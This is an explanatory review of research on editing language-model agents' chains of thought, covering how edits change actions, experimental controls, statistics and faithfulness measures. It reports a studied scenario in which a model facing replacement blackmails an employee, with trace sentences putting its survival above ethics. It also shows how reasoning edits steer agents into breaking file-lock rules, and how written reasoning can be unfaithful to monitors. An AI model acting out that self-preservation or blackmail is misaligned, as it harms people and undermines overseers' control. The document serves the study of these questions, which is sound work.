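# Do AI agents act on reasoning that someone else has edited?

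## How an agent's reasoning is edited and what it means for an action to follow

A language model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns, for example by issuing commands on a computer or calling a search tool. Most agents write some reasoning before they act. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, reads much like a person thinking aloud. Because the trace is ordinary text, anyone with the right access can stop the model partway, cut the trace short or rewrite it, and let the model continue from the edited text.

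*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) mentions several practical reasons to edit a model's reasoning: to give it the reasoning of a stronger model, to remove steps that might lead to unsafe output, to compress long traces, and to test whether a trace influenced the answer that followed. An edit can change what an agent does only if the agent's next action depends on the edited text. The strength of that dependence varies, and it is sometimes very weak.

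### One token at a time

A language model produces text in small pieces known as tokens: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes in everything that stands in its context (the instructions, the conversation so far, its own output up to that point) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks one, either the most probable or a weighted random draw, appends it to the context, and runs the model again. A sample in DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the Chinese company's reference page for programmers, has a greeting arriving as "Hello", then "!", and a little later "How" and "can". In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and output tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

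$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The formula has no term for who wrote the earlier tokens. If an experimenter deletes the model's last sentence and types a different one, the model computes its next token from the new sentence, and it has no separate memory of the old one. (Real systems do store intermediate results for text they have already processed, but they have to recompute these from the point of the change onward.)

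A prefill is text that a programmer puts into the model's own turn. Anthropic's *Create a Message* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with the model's reply already started as "The best answer is (". A letter is by far the most likely continuation.

The model does not have to treat inserted text as true. The original prompt is still in the context, and a correction that begins with "Wait" is a natural continuation of a mistake.

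### Where the reasoning sits

In an agent, text from outside alternates with text from the model. An observation comes in, such as a directory listing. The model writes its reasoning, then a command. The environment runs the command and returns the next observation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, a 2026 technical report on models from the company MiniMax, expresses the growing context in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is

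$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus [r_t, a_t] \oplus [o_t]$$

where $r_t$ is the reasoning, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ the observation that the action brings back, and $\oplus$ means "append". Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the same pattern for its Claude models, which can reason about each tool result before deciding what to do next. By the time the model writes the first token of a command, the reasoning is as much a part of the context as the observation.

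Developers choose whether a model's reasoning from earlier turns stays in its prompt. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) argues for keeping all of it. The default chat format of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, removes earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn. OpenAI also removed it for models before GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 keeps it. So an edit to the current turn's reasoning is always in the model's context when it acts, but an edit to an earlier turn's reasoning may have been removed by then.

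### A small edit, step by step

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a test environment simple enough to follow by hand. It holds three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. The opening observation gives each file's lock state. Every so often, a background job flips one file's lock and names the file but not its new state, so the agent has to work out the current state from the history.

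Suppose that beta.log starts out unlocked and the background job has toggled it once. The model writes that beta.log was unlocked, that one toggle makes it locked, and that it will therefore leave the file alone and move alpha.log. An edit could go like this:

1. The experimenter stops the model at the end of its reasoning, before it writes a command.
2. The experimenter changes the conclusion, so that the text now has beta.log unlocked and ready to move to the archive.
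3. The model receives the altered text as its own turn and continues from it.

At that point the experimenter can force an action by closing the reasoning and reading out a command immediately. In free continuation, the model may instead keep reasoning before it acts, and may come across the toggle again and retract the edited reasoning. If the next command moves beta.log, the action has followed the edit, and the agent has broken a rule that it had itself reasoned it should respect.

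Mouseli and Moayedi ran a version of this with whole traces. They made two copies of each history that differed in one file's initial lock value, had the model reason about each copy, and then swapped the reasoning. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 cases with its own reasoning, and in 39 with the reasoning written for the other copy. When the file really was unlocked and the model used its own reasoning, it moved the file in 37 cases, so the same reasoning led to the move about as often on the wrong history as on the right one.

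For the slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B, the same swap raised the count only from 7 to 12 of 303. This model moved the file in just 12 cases even when the file was unlocked. Its reasoning seldom led to a move, so the small increase is weak evidence that it failed to follow the swapped reasoning.

The example edit changes both the plan ("move it") and the fact ("unlocked"), which probably matters. In related cases where the lock never changed, editing only the statements about the lock changed the move in only one pair.

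### Two routes to an action

An agent's situation, meaning everything it has been told and has seen, can affect its action in two ways. It can shape the written reasoning, which then shapes the action, or it can affect the action directly. Both are possible for any agent of this kind because the model has access to the whole context when it writes the command.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both routes on multiple-choice questions. They added a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Write $x$ for the plain question and $x_h$ for the hinted one, $c$ and $c_h$ for the reasoning the model produces in each case, and $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer. Then

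$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

The test for the direct effect puts the hint in the question but uses reasoning from a run without it. The test for the indirect effect leaves the hint out of the question and uses reasoning from a run that included it. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was larger for Gemma 3 4B on two of the question sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in metadata that revealed the answer. When the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the right options in worked examples, more of the effect came through the reasoning. The share of a model's decision that depends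 on its written reasoning is apparently not fixed.

An edit swaps $c$ for some other text $c'$ and leaves the situation alone. Its effect on an action $a$ is therefore

$$P(a \mid x, c') - P(a \mid x, c)$$

If the model would take the same action whatever the trace contained, this difference is zero, however well $c'$ is written. If the situation only weakly favors an action, the new text determines what the model does. Between these extremes, an edit can shift the probabilities without changing the command, because the command changes only when another action becomes more probable. The locked files show a mild form of this effect when the history is edited instead of the trace. In the cases without a toggle, changing the history while keeping the trace fixed shifted the probability of a move but changed the move itself in at most two pairs.

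The two routes can also lead to opposite actions. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning in the toggled cases, it mostly followed the outdated opening value. It moved the file in 17 cases where the file was now locked and in 4 where it was now unlocked. With its own reasoning, the counts were 4 and 37. The model relied on the written reasoning to act on the current value, which makes an edit to that reasoning more likely to succeed.

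Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a maze task, reported in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. The open model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid, choosing one of four directions at each step. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. The model gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 0.25 for a random guess, and 0.92 over the last quarter. The forced moves also followed reasoning that the researchers had copied in from other decisions.

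*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), by contrast, looked at a simpler decision, whether to call a tool, and found it strongly predictable from the model's activations (the numbers computed inside the network) before the first token of reasoning. When the experimenters altered the activations to flip the decision, the reasoning that followed often justified the flipped choice.

Early prediction doesn't by itself establish the direct route, because a tendency that exists before the reasoning could still affect the action by shaping what the model writes. To tell the two routes apart, someone has to give the model contrary reasoning and see whether the action still follows the early tendency.

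Free continuation makes the results even a little harder to interpret, because the situation can also influence what the model writes after the edit. If the model rereads the toggle announcement and writes a new conclusion, it has rejected the edit, even if its command then follows the written reasoning exactly.

### Causing, explaining, steering

Discussions of whether reasoning "matters" tend to conflate three questions: whether the text causes the action, whether it truthfully explains the action, and whether an outsider can use it to steer the agent. The answers to these questions can differ greatly.

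Text can cause an outcome without explaining it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected 40 exam questions on which a hint drew a model towards a wrong answer, and for each question a trace that never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the same model each question with the opening sentences of its trace. The more of the trace they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The trace therefore carried the hint's influence, even though a reader could not have found the reason for the answer in it.

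Zaman and Srivastava think that many of these traces are incomplete rather than dishonest, since no short text can list everything that went into a computation. However, their automated check for whether a trace mentions the hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, so that classification is less reliable than their evidence that traces carry influence.

By contrast, a stated reason can have almost no effect on what an agent does. Macar and colleagues also studied a scenario in which a model acting as an office agent faces replacement and holds compromising information about an employee. Some of the traces that end in blackmail contain sentences about the model's own survival taking precedence over ethics. The experimenters removed these sentences, regenerated the rest of the trace many times, and kept the runs where the idea never came back. The distribution of outcomes barely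 changed, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means identical. Someone looking for the model's motive would have, mistakenly, picked out these sentences, but removing them would have done very little to prevent blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

Steering an agent toward a particular action is harder than just changing what it does, because the outsider has to find words that work. In the same scenario, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had effects mostly near zero, while replacements generated by the model itself had much larger effects. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which corrupts one step of a trace, cuts off the rest and makes the model continue, also found that being able to predict what a model would do did not give reliable control over it.

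Edited reasoning can also steer a model when it is false. The swapped traces in the file-system task were wrong about the lock, and Qwen3-8B still acted on them. A high follow rate (the share of trials in which the model takes the action that the inserted text calls for) is good evidence that the text has a causal effect on the model's actions and that this sort of edit can exploit it, but it is not evidence that the model's unedited reasoning is honest.

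### Who can make the edit

With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the experimenter controls the whole context and can write anything into the reasoning. A few hosted services also allow this. DeepSeek, for example, has a beta option that makes the model begin from a supplied prefix, and another field for the reasoning that comes before the answer.

The large American providers have instead become more restrictive. Anthropic used to accept prefilled replies, but not when extended thinking was on, so a user could write the start of the answer but not of the reasoning. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefilled replies at all, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software vendor Agno.

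The reasoning now comes back to the user as an encrypted block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface also checks that the preceding instructions, tools and messages are the ones that produced the block, and returns an error if they are not. This applies to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since August 31, 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's output, because users could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by changing the earlier conversation. Developers can still have the affected blocks dropped, but they can't reword the reasoning.

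OpenAI's position in late 2026 is much the same. According to its guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI hides the reasoning text and lets developers pass it back only in encrypted form. On some models, developers can choose whether reasoning from earlier turns stays in the context, but they have little other control over it.

Google returns summaries of the model's reasoning, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls thought summaries. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations that carry the reasoning state separately. The developer must send these back in later requests, and the checks are stricter from Gemini 3 onward. Rewriting a summary would presumably change nothing, because the model does not continue from the summary.

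The companies hold the weights of their own models, so they could run any of these experiments. Outsiders mostly can't, so the published evidence comes largely from Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, gpt-oss and similar open models, many of them small. Napa and colleagues tested whether four large open models could detect changes to their reasoning, and they suspect that the models most likely to do so are the proprietary ones they couldn't edit.

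## Designing a test of whether an edit changes the action

Suppose an experimenter writes into an agent's reasoning that beta.log is unlocked, and the agent then moves beta.log. The agent might have moved the file anyway, or any interruption at that point might have changed its action. To attribute the move to the edit's content, the experimenter has to know how often the agent would have moved the file without those particular words.

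The experimenter first chooses decisions on which the model usually takes the same action, then writes an edit to its reasoning that calls for a different action. The experimenter also prepares control versions, runs every version many times, and scores the actions.

### Choosing the decisions and writing the edit

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Such requests have no single right answer, but Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists. To find these requests, they sampled 50 answers to each candidate from DeepSeek-R1 and kept the request only if one item appeared in at least 80% of them. An edit that tells the model to leave Einstein out therefore asks for a list the model would almost never produce without the edit.

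A preference can also depend on how the question is worded. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, started with 1,527 either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven rewordings and kept those for which the model always made the same choice. They deliberately used low-stakes questions because, if the inserted text argues for something harmful, the model may refuse because of its safety training, and that refusal is little evidence of how it treats edited reasoning.

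Very stable decisions are probably the hardest to change, so a low follow rate on them may not carry over to less stable ones. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead picked ten maths problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, to see which sentences affect the outcome. An experimenter can cover both kinds of decision by measuring how strongly the model prefers its usual action and reporting results for firm and weak preferences separately.

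The edit has to point to one particular alternative, and it's easy to write an edit that doesn't. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in a correct worked solution and had the model continue from there. They checked by hand that the final answer depended on that number. Without this check, a correct final answer could mean either that the model had repaired the mistake or that the mistake didn't affect the answer. Wang and colleagues automated a similar check by showing another model only the inserted text and asking it to predict the choice. They dropped every item where the prediction didn't match the intended option.

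### What each control rules out

The simplest control is to leave the trace unedited. The experimenter stops the model at the same point and lets it continue from its own words, which gives the usual rate of each action. Running this control twice checks the whole setup, because any difference between the two runs must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model.

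A neutral sentence has roughly the form and length of the edit but names no action. It controls for the effect of interrupting the reasoning. A sentence about double-checking, for example, might change a model's action whatever comes after it. In the grid-world test by Okcu and colleagues, a neutral sentence alone changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. If the researchers had compared edited traces only with untouched ones, they could have attributed some of those changes to the content of the edit.

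A supporting sentence argues for the action the model already prefers. If the model responds to the content of an edit, a supporting sentence should make that action more likely and a contrary sentence should make it less likely. If both make it less likely, the insertions are only disrupting the model. Okcu and colleagues found that a supporting sentence raised the average probability of the preferred move from 0.757 to 0.989.

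Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it acts, so a long insertion could help or hurt through its length alone. Filler of equal length tests for this effect. Mouseli and Moayedi replaced each token of Qwen3-8B's reasoning with a dot. The model then broke the lock rule in 47% of its attempts to move or delete a file, about the same as with no reasoning (50%) and far more than with its own reasoning (6%). This control matters most when the experimenter replaces a whole trace, and much less for a single added sentence.

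The last control puts the same text in the user's prompt to test whether it has to be in the model's reasoning to have its effect. Hao and colleagues tried this on one request, for the five most important American presidents, with an instruction to avoid Lincoln. DeepSeek-R1 left Lincoln out whether the instruction was in the user's prompt, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the reasoning, although it attributed the instruction differently in each case. A single request is thin evidence, but it shows how a model could have a high follow rate for edited reasoning simply because it follows the same text wherever it appears.

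Few experiments use all five. The main experiment by Hao and colleagues compared its insertions only with unedited runs, not with a neutral insertion. That omission would matter a lot for an effect of ten percentage points, but it hardly matters here. The share of Qwen3-8B's lists that named the expected item fell from 99.6% to 7.8% after the more extreme instruction, and it's hard to believe that a neutral sentence would do the same.

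### How many runs

A model picks tokens partly at random, so the same edit can lead to different actions on different runs. Macar and colleagues argue that a handful of runs is too few for causal claims, and they sampled 100 continuations from each point they studied. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, 2026) sampled only eight per edit, but across hundreds of problems.

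Which is better depends on the claim. To establish what one sentence did in one trace, there is no substitute for many continuations of that trace. To estimate how often a kind of edit works in general, more decisions are worth more than more repeats. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, explain why with the variance of an average over $n$ tasks run $T$ times each:

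$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same task. With a fixed budget of $nT$ runs, the second term stays the same, so only a larger $n$ lowers the standard error. In their example, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

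Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, because this changes the behavior under study and can make the results noisier. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the minimum variance of the scores.

### Follow rate and net effect

The net effect is the follow rate minus the rate at which the model takes the target action, the one the inserted text calls for, under the neutral control:

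$$\text{net effect} = \hat p_{\text{edit}} - \hat p_{\text{neutral}}$$

Both rates should count every trial, including those where the agent did nothing relevant. Leaving those trials out can mislead, as the file-system experiment shows. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for another history, 23 of its 28 attempts on files broke the lock rule, compared with 22 of 44 with no reasoning. The violation rate per attempt rose from 50% to 82%, but the rate per prompt barely changed because the agent made fewer attempts.

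Here is a worked example with invented numbers. The target action occurs in 120 of 200 edited trials and in 20 of 200 separate trials with the neutral sentence. The follow rate is 60%, the control rate is 10%, and the net effect is 50 percentage points. If all the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.041$$

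and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 42 to 58 points.

Agents' decisions are rarely independent, though. Decisions from the same episode share the same files, history and earlier mistakes, so if an edit works on one of them it's more likely to work on the next. Suppose that the 200 decisions in each condition come in groups of five from 40 episodes, and that the correlation between outcomes within an episode is 0.5. For groups of size $m$ with correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by the factor

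$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$$

The 200 trials carry as much information as about 67 independent ones, so the standard error rises by a factor of √3, to about 0.070, and the interval widens to about 36 to 64 points.

The correlation of 0.5 is also invented, but it's plausible. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 for repeated runs of the same task on GAIA, a test of tool-using assistants, though repeated runs of one task aren't quite the same as successive decisions in one episode. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that accounting for grouped questions tripled the standard error.

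Researchers often resample instead of using the formula. Mouseli and Moayedi drew whole episodes at random with replacement thousands of times, recomputed the result each time, and took the middle 95% of those results as the interval. They also ran their conditions on the same saved decisions, so the conditions can be compared decision by decision. This pairing usually narrows the interval because differences between easy and hard decisions largely cancel out.

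### Forced action and free continuation

Whether a test forces the model to act immediately or lets it continue freely can change which text appears to matter. Bogdan and colleagues tried both methods on the same maths traces. When they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, sentences that carried out calculations shifted the answers most. When they regenerated the rest of the trace with and without a given sentence, plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered more.

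They explain the difference with the example of a step that the answer needs but that the model reliably reaches late in the trace. If the experimenter forces an answer before that step, the answer is poor whatever came earlier, so the plan that leads to the step looks unimportant. If the model continues freely, changing the plan can change everything after it, while a calculation the model was going to do anyway is given little importance.

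A forced action measures which action the model takes immediately after the inserted text, while free continuation measures how the edit affects an agent that is left to work, which is closer to ordinary use. The follow rate under free continuation may be lower if the model rereads the history and retracts the claim. It could also be higher if the edit starts a plan that takes a while to affect the action. Running both tests on the same edits helps show where the effect is lost. For example, a follow rate of 90% with forced actions and 30% with free continuation would mean that later reasoning undoes most of the effect.

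Forced actions need no repeated runs, because the experimenter can read the probability of each action directly. Cutting a model off may produce an artificial choice, but Okcu and colleagues found some evidence against this, at least near the end of the trace. At the last place they checked, the forced move matched the move the model went on to make in all 1,276 decisions.

### Why a fall in accuracy is not enough

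Many experiments on edited reasoning report only whether the final answer was still correct. A wrong answer after a misleading edit doesn't necessarily mean that the model followed the edit, because it could have become confused, stopped too early or made an unrelated mistake.

In the clearest example, von Recum and colleagues applied seven kinds of edit to correct traces, including false facts and faulty steps. A paraphrase that kept the meaning of the reasoning lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it contained no wrong claim for the models to follow. The researchers think the change in style did the harm by removing expressions of doubt that help models catch mistakes. Their main score measures whether most of the eight continuations were correct, so it can't distinguish this effect from a model adopting a false fact.

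An answer counts as following the edit only if it is the specific wrong answer that the edit implies. If the edit changes a 7 to an 8, the experimenter works out what answer the 8 leads to and counts only that answer. Likewise, if inserted reasoning calls for moving beta.log and the agent deletes report.txt, something has gone wrong, but the agent hasn't followed the edit.

### Scoring the outcomes

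Trials that don't end in the target action can differ greatly, so it's worth scoring several outcomes separately. Suppose again that beta.log is locked, but the reasoning has been edited to describe it as unlocked and ready to move.

- Followed: the agent moves beta.log.
- Ignored: the agent leaves beta.log alone, and its reasoning never takes up the inserted claim. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often ignored inserted text even when it was the correct solution.
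- Corrected aloud: the reasoning identifies the mistake, perhaps by going back to the toggle, and the agent leaves the file alone.
- Accepted in the reasoning but not in the action: the reasoning repeats that beta.log is unlocked and should move, but the command does something else.
- Disowned: the model states that the inserted text was not its own.

Yee and colleagues distinguished corrections that name the error from silent returns to the right answer, and the same experimental changes affected the two differently. Searching for the word "Wait" won't separate them. In one of von Recum and colleagues' examples, the model wrote "Wait" after a correct inserted step, checked the step, and agreed with it.

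An edit that changes the reasoning but not the action is easy to mistake for one that the model ignored. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agents' failures, calls this kind of failure action mismatch, meaning that the action does not fit the purpose stated in the reasoning step just before it. A related mismatch can appear over a longer stretch of text. Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before and after each insertion in their blackmail scenario. Handwritten sentences shifted the plan locally in about 65% of cases, but their effect on the final outcome was mostly near zero.

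Disowning needs its own yes-or-no score because it can accompany any of the other outcomes. Wang and colleagues asked models afterwards whether any of their earlier text had come from someone else. When the inserted text was the opening of an answer, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it and still kept to its position in 28% of trials. The question should come after the action, because asking it earlier could make the model suspicious.

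Software can check whether a file moved, but scoring the other outcomes requires reading the reasoning. Yee and colleagues could not build an accurate automatic scorer for error recovery, so they annotated the responses by hand. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each model had moved away from the inserted position, and its judgments closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models can make the same mistakes, so having people score a sample would be a stronger check.

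## Checking whether the outcome depends on the written reasoning at all

A check that takes less work than writing and scoring contrary edits is to remove some of the reasoning and see whether the model does the same thing anyway. If it does, the outcome apparently didn't depend on the missing text. Researchers have run this check since at least 2023, mostly on question answering rather than on agents. It shows fairly well which tasks depend on written reasoning, but it is a much worse guide to what a contrary edit would do.

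### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, investigated whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. They couldn't observe the real process, so they tried to rule out particular ways the reasoning might be unfaithful. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and was trained as a chat assistant. It answered questions from eight multiple-choice sets, and they sampled its reasoning 100 times per question. The reasoning averaged four sentences, which is very short by current standards.

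The example question is what 5! equals. The model writes that 5! = 1×2×3×4×5, that the product is 120, and that the final answer is therefore 120. Each test changes this reasoning in a different way.

- Early answering: the experimenter truncates the trace, for example after the first sentence, and asks for the answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues did this at every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and recorded how often the answer matched the one from the full trace.
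- Adding mistakes: another model rewrites one sentence so that, say, the product comes to 100. The experimenter deletes everything after that sentence, and the original model continues reasoning from the mistake before it answers.
- Paraphrasing: a model that can't see the question rewords the opening sentences, and the original model continues from there. This tests whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss.
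- Filler: a row of dots replaces the whole trace, to check for a benefit from the extra computation alone.

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every question set. The dots gave no improvement, and on two sets long rows of them made the model slightly worse. Mouseli and Moayedi later got a consistent result with dots in a file system. However, von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing consistently harmed newer reasoning models.

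### Reading the early-answering curve

Early answering produces a curve of the share of answers that match the full-trace answer against the share of the trace the model received. The curve has to reach 100% once the model has the full trace, so how early it approaches 100% is the informative part. If it starts near 100%, the model almost always gives the same answer with no reasoning. If it stays low until the last sentences, the answer takes shape late, as on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where the match rate stayed low until the final two steps.

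The area over the curve (AOC) condenses this into one number. If $m(s)$ is the share of matching answers when the model gets a fraction $s$ of the trace, then

$$\mathrm{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - m(s)\bigr)\,ds$$

with a weighted average over traces of different lengths. An AOC of zero means that truncation never changes the answer. AQuA's 0.44 means, roughly, that a cut at a random place changed the answer 44% of the time. Lanham and colleagues computed the same quantity for inserted mistakes.

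| Question set | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
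| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three science sets, compared with more than 60% on AQuA.

The accuracy a model gained from reasoning was a poor guide to how much its answers depended on that reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about one percentage point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest AOC. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the model less accurate, but truncating it changed the answers more than on four datasets where reasoning helped. An experimenter therefore can't use the accuracy gain to find out where edits might work.

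Lanham and colleagues also tested models of different sizes, measuring how often each gave a different answer with full reasoning than with none. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from reasoning, and on six of the sets they also changed their answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model.

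They then repeated the comparison on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, where they could control the difficulty. Models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. How much a model relies on the trace therefore seems to depend on how hard the task is for that model. We shouldn't expect a follow rate measured on one model to hold for a much stronger model on the same task.

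### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes once its answer is settled. It can still be true. For example, a model that memorized 5! = 120 in training can write out a correct multiplication, even though the multiplication didn't produce the answer.

Truncation gives only indirect evidence of this, because it shows that the model can answer without the text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked inside the model for its answer before it had written anything. They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

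The last token before the reasoning was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the activations there, averaged them separately over questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, activations that point closer to the direction of $\mathbf{w}$ predict a "yes". The AUC of these predictions is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On anachronisms and social questions, the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. On logical deduction, it ranged only from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also tended to help most on deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so the models probably worked out many of those answers as they wrote.

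To test whether this direction has any causal role, Cox and colleagues added multiples of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations while the model was writing, pushing it towards the opposite answer. They compared this with equally large pushes in a random direction at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$, because a large enough push in any direction disrupts the reasoning, and a model that is guessing will flip its answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. Pushing along $\mathbf{w}$ flipped more answers than pushing in the random direction. They acknowledge that some of this effect may not have come through the reasoning, since the push continued while the model wrote its answer and could have changed the answer directly.

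In one of these flipped runs, the model's trace invented the premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about sport plausible. In another, the model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" to be implausible. An editor checking the reasoning about limes would have found no error to fix.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, go further and argue that answers mostly bypass the reasoning, even when it is verbose. They call this causal bypass. They gave a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, questions with handwritten reasoning. At the positions of the reasoning, they replaced the model's activations with those from a run without any reasoning, and measured the drop $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ in the log-probability of a fixed answer. They made the same replacement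 at randomly chosen positions elsewhere in the prompt, which gave a control drop $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. Their score for the influence of the reasoning is

$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

A score of zero means disturbing the reasoning did no more damage than disturbing other text. Four of the eight questions scored zero, including both versions of a question about which country has Paris as its capital. A logic question with faulty reasoning scored highest, at 0.56 in the paper's table, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 0.375.

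With only eight questions and a model of this size, the study is a pilot and can't establish that bypass is the usual case. The scores are also averages over the model's layers, and on several arithmetic and logic questions particular layers reached the maximum of 1. The claim about verbose reasoning is weaker still, because the handwritten traces were only a few lines long, and the longer, more elaborate ones came from a separate test that scored the wording of the reasoning, not its influence. At most, the pilot's results are consistent with the larger studies' finding that answers to simple factual questions depend least on the written reasoning.

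Models trained to reason at length may behave differently. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on gpt-oss-20b, their predictions were considerably worse on everything except anachronisms, and steering worked barely better than the random direction. They suspect that such a model computes most of its answers during the reasoning. This result covers only one model, and steering may have failed because the method was poor. Still, it fits Okcu and colleagues' finding that, when the same model navigated a maze, its preference for a move grew as it reasoned.

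### Why hard problems should need the text

The structure of transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, gives a reason to expect that outcomes depend more on the written reasoning when problems are harder. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, for the current token and all earlier ones, but not from the layers above. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one pass. To do more steps, the model has to write out a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack so the calculation can continue.

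*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the written reasoning at some point. This may also be why dots don't help. They let the model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't carry an intermediate result back to the model's first layer.

In practice a model may need the text long before it reaches this limit. Qwen3-8B couldn't reliably keep track of a single lock toggle in Mouseli and Moayedi's file system without writing it down. The argument also doesn't cover problems below the limit, where a model could use the text, internal computation, or both.

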